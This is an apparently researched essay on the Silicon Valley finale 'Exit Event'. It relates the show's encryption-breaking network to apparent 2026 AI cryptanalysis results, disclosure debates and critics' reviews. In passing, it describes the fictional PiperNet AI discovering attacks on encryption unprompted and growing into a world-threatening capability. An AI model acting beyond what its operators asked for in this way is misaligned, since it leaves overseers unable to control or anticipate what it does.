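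Anthropic's private review took 14 days. Chen's paper also caused alarm, but anyone worried by it could read the argument, whereas in November 2026 most people had only rumours. Chen could safely publish immediately because no quantum computer could run his attack, but doing the same with PiperNet would be reckless because it needs only phones.

Nine days before the review group appeared, Peikert called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes his warning that the present uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could make people abandon sound encryption.

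A failed attack is evidence that a method is secure, though often weak evidence. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 1 percent chance that a method has a serious flaw, and that a particular AI model would find the flaw half the time. If the model searches and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99), or about 0.5 percent. When companies publish only their successes, outsiders can't tell whether a company never tried to break RSA with its model, tried and failed, or succeeded and kept it secret. Regular reports of failure would have made the November rumours less believable. But a detailed account of an attack that nearly worked could help somebody finish it.

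More publication would also mean more work for reviewers, and a group of 21 volunteers could easily have too much to read. Green warned on Cryptography Engineering in July that models are much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones, so human attention may be needed more than ever.

### What reviewers could have done for the founders

No such group existed in December 2019, but the founders could have approached two or three of the people who later joined it. The founders should first have asked them whether PiperNet had really broken any encryption, because the only evidence was one missing full stop and one night of Richard's calculations. A reviewer could have tested this by sending a thousand encrypted files over PiperNet, all taken from a computer that had never run its software. If every file arrived unaltered, PiperNet had probably been reading messages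 on users' phones before the phones encrypted them. That would have been a scandal, but the engineers could have fixed the problem and still launched.

If some files arrived altered, the reviewers could measure PiperNet's ability with three problems to which only they knew the answers:

- a discrete logarithm with a 2,048-bit prime modulus
- a discrete logarithm on a standard elliptic curve
- a 2,048-bit RSA number to factor

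The results would largely determine what to do next. If PiperNet could solve only the problem with the prime modulus, elliptic curves could replace the older form of Diffie-Hellman, since nearly every browser and phone in 2019 already supported them. Reviewers could have asked browser makers and large websites to turn off the older form, which was already going out of use, without attracting much curiosity. If PiperNet could solve all three problems, almost all public-key encryption would be in danger. The founders try to hide what PiperNet can do without finding out which of these is true.

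Telling outside reviewers would also make a leak more likely. At the earlier assumed rate of 1 percent per person per year, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 33 percent (1 − 0.99^40) with five founders and three reviewers. If the founders told all 21 members of the review group, it would be about 73 percent (1 − 0.99^130). The risk may be even higher. Anthropic's result set off public rumours within eight days of reaching cryptographers, although some of those rumours may have started elsewhere.

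### A practical break with nothing to replace the encryption

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw while it is still secret. Reviewers can confirm a break and tell the right people, but they can't replace the world's encryption. About 70 percent of internet traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection, according to Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre in LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. But he compared the remaining work to the Y2K bug, because engineers will have to work on every piece of software that communicates over the internet. The centre wants organisations with critical systems to finish by January 2031. An AI company that found a practical attack today would have to keep it secret for more than four years just to reach that deadline.

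In 2019 the founders would have needed much longer. Reviewers could have started with software updates, since engineers had already published specifications for hash-based signatures, which PiperNet couldn't forge. If manufacturers had adopted those signatures first, they could have delivered later fixes safely. Replacing key agreement would have been harder. Google had tried a post-quantum method in Chrome in 2016, but no government had approved one.

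Choosing a replacement in haste would also have been dangerous. SIKE, one of NIST's 26 remaining candidates in 2019, attracted engineers because its keys were so short. In 2022 two Belgian mathematicians, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. If a secret warning had pushed companies to choose a replacement in 2020, some might have chosen SIKE. Following the review group's advice to combine methods based on different mathematics would have limited the damage, but only if at least one of the other methods remained unbroken.

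Reviewers also can't order a company to delay publication, stop a government from using an attack for spying, prevent a rival from finding it, or take back messages that somebody has already recorded. During the November scare, analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis suggested that AI companies might be withholding results with no date for disclosure, because the world can't make the necessary repairs in time. The founders would be in that position if PiperNet could solve all three problems. They could tell a few reviewers and begin the repairs, but they would still have to hide the method for years.

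## How critics and technologists received the episode

Most critics who reviewed "Exit Event" in December 2019 liked it. They disagreed about whether anybody in the real technology industry would make the founders' sacrifice, and about whether Richard got off too lightly. They wrote little about the cryptography.

Public opinion of technology companies had worsened since the series began in 2014. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley's final season puts Pied Piper at the top* observed that these companies had once seemed amusingly disconnected from reality and now seemed almost callous. According to Primetimer, Judge had nevertheless hinted that the finale could show the industry's redemption. Salon (2019) contrasted the series' humble ending with the extreme hype around the last season of *Game of Thrones*, HBO's biggest drama.

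### A warning, a tragedy or an easy way out

Les Chappell of The A.V. Club gave the finale an A. He thought PiperNet made a perfect final obstacle because Richard had set out to guarantee a private internet and had built something that abolished privacy. This fit what Chappell saw as a central theme of the series, that everyone causes their own destruction. He had little doubt about what Richard would choose. Richard had behaved badly several times over the six seasons and barely pulled back, but Chappell didn't think he would destroy everything for profit.

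Brian Lowry's CNN review, reprinted by KVIA as *‘Silicon Valley’ cleverly follows the Pied Piper story to a logical end*, praised the finale as an "unexpectedly sobering cautionary tale" about technology out of control. Lowry, who noted that AT&T owned both CNN and HBO, admired the founders for a quiet heroism that they couldn't share with anyone. But he called the danger a "glitch", while Gilfoyle insists in dialogue quoted by The Federalist that "it's a feature, not a bug". If it were a glitch, the company could fix it and launch a month later, and the founders would have no dilemma.

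Rowles thought the founders had chosen honour over money and called their failure their ultimate success. Paste agreed that the failure saved the world but drew a much gloomier lesson. Pied Piper's founders, unlike the people who run Hooli, mostly meant well and still built something that could destroy the world. The review concluded that nobody gains that much money or power by doing anything good. The plot doesn't support so broad a claim, since PiperNet becomes dangerous through an ability nobody wanted or expected.

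Paste also read the student who has never heard of Pied Piper as a comment on the industry's short memory. But the founders are partly responsible for her ignorance, because they hid the reason the launch failed. Even if she had studied the company's history, she would have found only an account of incompetent engineers whose launch attracted rats.

Other critics found the ending weak. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *‘Silicon Valley’ Ends With a Whimper*, called it boring and not particularly funny, and said it indulged its creators more than its viewers. They still praised the series in their Fortune newsletter, and liked how the last episode mocked the industry's phony talk of changing the world. Hank Stuever, in a review that News India Times reprinted as *‘Silicon Valley’ is done*, called the finale "somewhat disappointingly soft", but credited the series with warning viewers about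 the privacy they were giving away for free.

Gallaga, writing for Book and Film Globe, complains that the founders' choice is too easy to be a real test of Richard's character. He argues that by the final season Richard has become a terrible leader who rationalises his way into bad policies, but the finale makes the danger so enormous that only a supervillain would launch.

Gallaga is right that a smaller danger would have tested Richard harder. If PiperNet had leaked one message in a million, the founders could have told themselves they would fix the leak after the launch. But the writers needed a danger large enough to explain why five people would wreck their own company.

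### Whether a real company would do it

Engadget's *We need more tech satire like HBO's 'Silicon Valley'* (2019) accepted that launching PiperNet could ruin computer security around the world, and found the ending hopeful but unrealistic. It called the company's noble death an "aspirational fantasy" in an industry addicted to huge valuations and growing user numbers. It had similar doubts about an earlier episode in which Richard turns down $1 billion for a tenth of the company from an investor who wants its users' data.

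Chappell's confidence in Richard doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns what Richard would do, while Engadget is writing about what the industry rewards. Both can be right if Richard is unusual. An industry that selects for growth would tend to replace chief executives like him, as Pied Piper's investors did in the third season.

The Federalist called the destruction of the network both unsatisfying and unrealistic, because people invent technology in order to use it. Its critic thought the founders' real mistake came much earlier, when they made one quick fix after another without thinking about what the finished system would do. In the critic's view, technologists often know why they are doing something without understanding what they are doing. That description fits Richard well, since he merged his code with Son of Anton in a few hours during a crisis.

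The same review quotes Neil Postman's warning in *Technopoly* (1992) that a growing supply of information strains the means of controlling it. The warning fits PiperNet only loosely. Postman feared that people with too much information would lose their sense of meaning and purpose, whereas PiperNet would expose information that its owners had deliberately kept private.

Engadget's case has weakened a little since 2019. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed valuable models, so companies do sometimes give up money for safety. But they kept the models, explained the delays and went on competing, which is less drastic than what Engadget called a fantasy.

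### Josephine Wolff and the professor of ethics

The most substantial criticism came from Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. Writing in Slate two days after the broadcast, she argued that the finale was too cynical because it dismissed technology ethics, and the academic field that studies it, as a useless joke.

The joke begins two episodes earlier. Bloomberg Opinion's *‘Silicon Valley’ Exits With Serious Points About Big Tech* explains that Richard's enemy Gavin Belson, after losing his job as head of Hooli, reinvents himself as a champion of ethics in technology, which he calls "tethics". Every important executive in the industry signs his pledge and gives money towards a Belson Institute of Tethics. Belson turns out to have copied every line of the pledge from the mission statements of companies such as Starbucks and Applebee's. Ten years later, Richard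 is the Gavin Belson Professor of Ethics in Technology at Stanford. The university's president is his old friend Nelson "Big Head" Bighetti, who has been promoted throughout the series without showing any ability.

In a passage quoted in Primetimer's *Silicon Valley made a mistake with a series finale*, Wolff says the show is "absolutely right" to attack toothless, feel-good talk about ethics, and that vague principles full of jargon can easily take the place of real change. But she doesn't think this justifies dismissing principles altogether. She argues that some help people design better technology, and that empty ones should be made "concrete, real, and enforceable".

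Pied Piper can serve as an example of her three words. Richard's promise to Congress that the company would never collect its users' data is a principle, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to check. A concrete rule would require the company to send encrypted test files through PiperNet before every launch and postpone the launch if any arrived altered. To make the rule enforceable, an outside inspector could run the test and have the power to stop the launch.

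Such a rule would have helped the founders, who discover the danger by luck. If Richard had typed the usual three full stops, he would have had no reason to suspect anything and the launch would have gone ahead.

Berg saw his characters' conduct more favourably. In remarks excerpted in Primetimer's *Silicon Valley ends with one of its darkest and most far-reaching episodes*, he contrasted them with companies that knowingly keep harming their users, saying that "our guys had the foresight and the moral judgment to shut it down". The founders show moral judgment, but Berg overstates their foresight.

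Berg's remark also shows that the episode is less cynical than Wolff's summary suggests. The plot centers on an ethical choice, and the founders sacrifice a great deal to make it. The writers seem to trust decent people and distrust pledges. That position is coherent, but it leaves everyone else dependent on whoever is in charge, a weakness that enforceable principles are meant to correct.

Dinesh understands the problem better than anyone else in the episode. He has the others revoke his access, which gives him a concrete rule that someone else enforces. The writers treat this as both funny and wise.

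One defence of the professorship is that the joke is about the donor. Belson has bought a reputation for ethics, and Richard has to carry his enemy's name in his job title. Richard is well qualified for the post because he gave up a fortune to prevent a disaster, but he can't tell his students about it. When the documentary maker asks whether Pied Piper made the world a better place, he answers, "I think we did OK," which must sound to the film crew like a failed founder being kind to himself.

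Real discussions of ethics at Stanford that season gave both sides some support. IEEE Spectrum's *Is it Time for Tech to Stop Moving Fast and Breaking Things?* reported on a 900-person AI conference there and compared the speeches with a line of Richard's from an earlier episode. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the audience that it was important to debate the ethics of what the industry was doing, a statement that would fit easily in Belson's pledge. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wanted a debate about which tasks should stay in public hands. Her question is closer to what Wolff was asking for, because a government could turn the answer into law.

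Kumail Nanjiani, who plays Dinesh, had reached a view like Wolff's before the finale. He visited technology companies to research the role and asked about the ethical problems he noticed. The Frailest Thing's *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics to Technology* quotes him saying the people he met were "shocked at being asked" and didn't even have a rehearsed answer. He also warned that "you can't put this stuff back in the box", though his character later helps to do so.

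### Bill Gates and the other insiders

Several people from the industry appear in the finale as themselves, including Gates, the technology journalists Kara Swisher and Emily Chang, and Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter who also advised the show. Gates had already recommended the series on his blog in 2018 to anyone who wanted to understand how Silicon Valley works. He wrote that when friends there refuse to watch it, he tells them it mocks them no more than they deserve.

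A reader of Morrow's review in the Palo Alto Daily Post stopped laughing when Gates appeared, commenting that he had destroyed many businesses in the Valley and was now trying to repair his legacy. This is a reasonable worry about satire in general, because a powerful man who joins in a joke about his industry looks modest and gives up nothing. Here the writers at least gave Gates a useful part, as the only interviewee who suspects that the public story is false.

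The consultants gave the series accuracy that most viewers would never notice. In the first season, a Stanford professor helped the writers get the mathematics of an obscene joke right. The finale's line about a polynomial-time solution to the discrete logarithm is also precise enough for an expert to dispute.

### Viewers who questioned the mathematics

Neither the computer scientist Lance Fortnow nor the reader who corrected his complexity theory complained that the premise was absurd. Viewers were less patient in *The final season of Silicon Valley*, a discussion on the Straight Dope, a general message board. One disliked the last episodes for turning into "full-blown science fiction" about an AI doing impossible mathematics. "Impossible" is too strong, but the complaint is fair about how the story changed. For most of the series, viewers had to believe in only one remarkable compression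 algorithm. The last episodes added an AI that outdid decades of research within days.

Another viewer thought the writers had over-engineered the plot to force the conclusion they wanted. The person who started the discussion loved the deliberate public failure and called it a bold choice. A viewer who had worked in a data centre for 13 years was uncomfortable with John, the data-centre engineer, because he was too familiar.

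The participants also speculated about the missing thumb drive. One suggested that Gilfoyle and Dinesh might have used the code to start their security firm. If so, they would have made no sacrifice, because they would have ruined their investors and colleagues and kept the valuable part for themselves. The episode doesn't confirm the theory or rule it out, and the founders' secrecy means that no outsider could check.

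We can't generalize from these few comments to what programmers or cryptographers thought of the founders' choice, especially since most of the commenters don't say what they do for a living.

### Judge and Berg look back in 2026

Judge and Berg discussed the finale again in The Ankler's *‘Silicon Valley’ Creators* (2026), a podcast interview about the series. Judge said people may find it "more relevant now, actually, with all that's going on with AI". This is a modest claim, since a story can become more relevant as its subject becomes more important, whether or not its author predicted anything.

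Berg was harsher about the industry in 2026 than he had been in 2019. In 2019 he had heard of people who were ashamed to name the technology company they worked for, and he thought some of them were starting to worry about being held accountable. In 2026 he said the show's premise had always been that people who claim to improve the world are secretly ruthless capitalists, and that now "I don't think anyone's even pretending anymore".

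Berg's remark may be true of other parts of the industry, but it doesn't describe the AI companies very well. If the critics who see Anthropic's delays as publicity are right, the pretence he satirised continues, and if they are wrong, at least one company sometimes means what it says.

### Citation, prediction and influence

People still cite the series. In February 2026, The Daily Dot (2026) collected posts from X about how well it had aged, after a user used AI to make a version of its opening credits covering the years since it ended. One post called the series a documentary, and another imagined Gavin Belson abandoning technology for physics after an encounter with Claude. None of the posts mentions the finale or encryption. They appeared about two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and nine months before the encryption rumours, so they can't be comparisons with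 either event.

There is less evidence that people cite the finale in particular. Fortnow used it as an example when discussing P versus NP, not AI safety. Judge's interview connects it with AI only in general terms. Little here suggests that the episode has become a standard example for people who work on AI safety, though its plot would suit them.

At least two of the episode's ideas were not predictions, because they already existed. One was a machine that breaks all codes. In the film *Sneakers* (1992), a mathematician builds a small box that can decrypt American communications, and the heroes remove its essential part before handing it to the National Security Agency. Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, helped with the mathematician's lecture in the film. The second idea was withholding an AI model, which OpenAI had already done with GPT-2.

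The episode more plausibly anticipated an AI that finds new attacks on encryption, which happened in 2026. The match is partial because researchers asked for those attacks, whereas PiperNet's AI found its own without being asked by its engineers. Berg told an interviewer in 2019 that the writers "just got super lucky" when the industry went from being smug to worrying that it might have broken the world.

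To claim that the episode influenced anyone, we would need evidence about how a decision was made. The White House response to *WarGames* (1983), a film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, is an example of such evidence. Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his senior military officer whether something like that could happen. The officer investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers.

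No similar record is known for "Exit Event". The episode can't have affected the GPT-2 decision, which came before it aired, and reasons such as unfinished safeguards and failed tests are enough to explain the companies' later decisions. Mark Chen's warning to OpenAI's staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" sounds remarkably like Gilfoyle, but he needn't have seen the show, since the progress of his own models was reason enough to worry.
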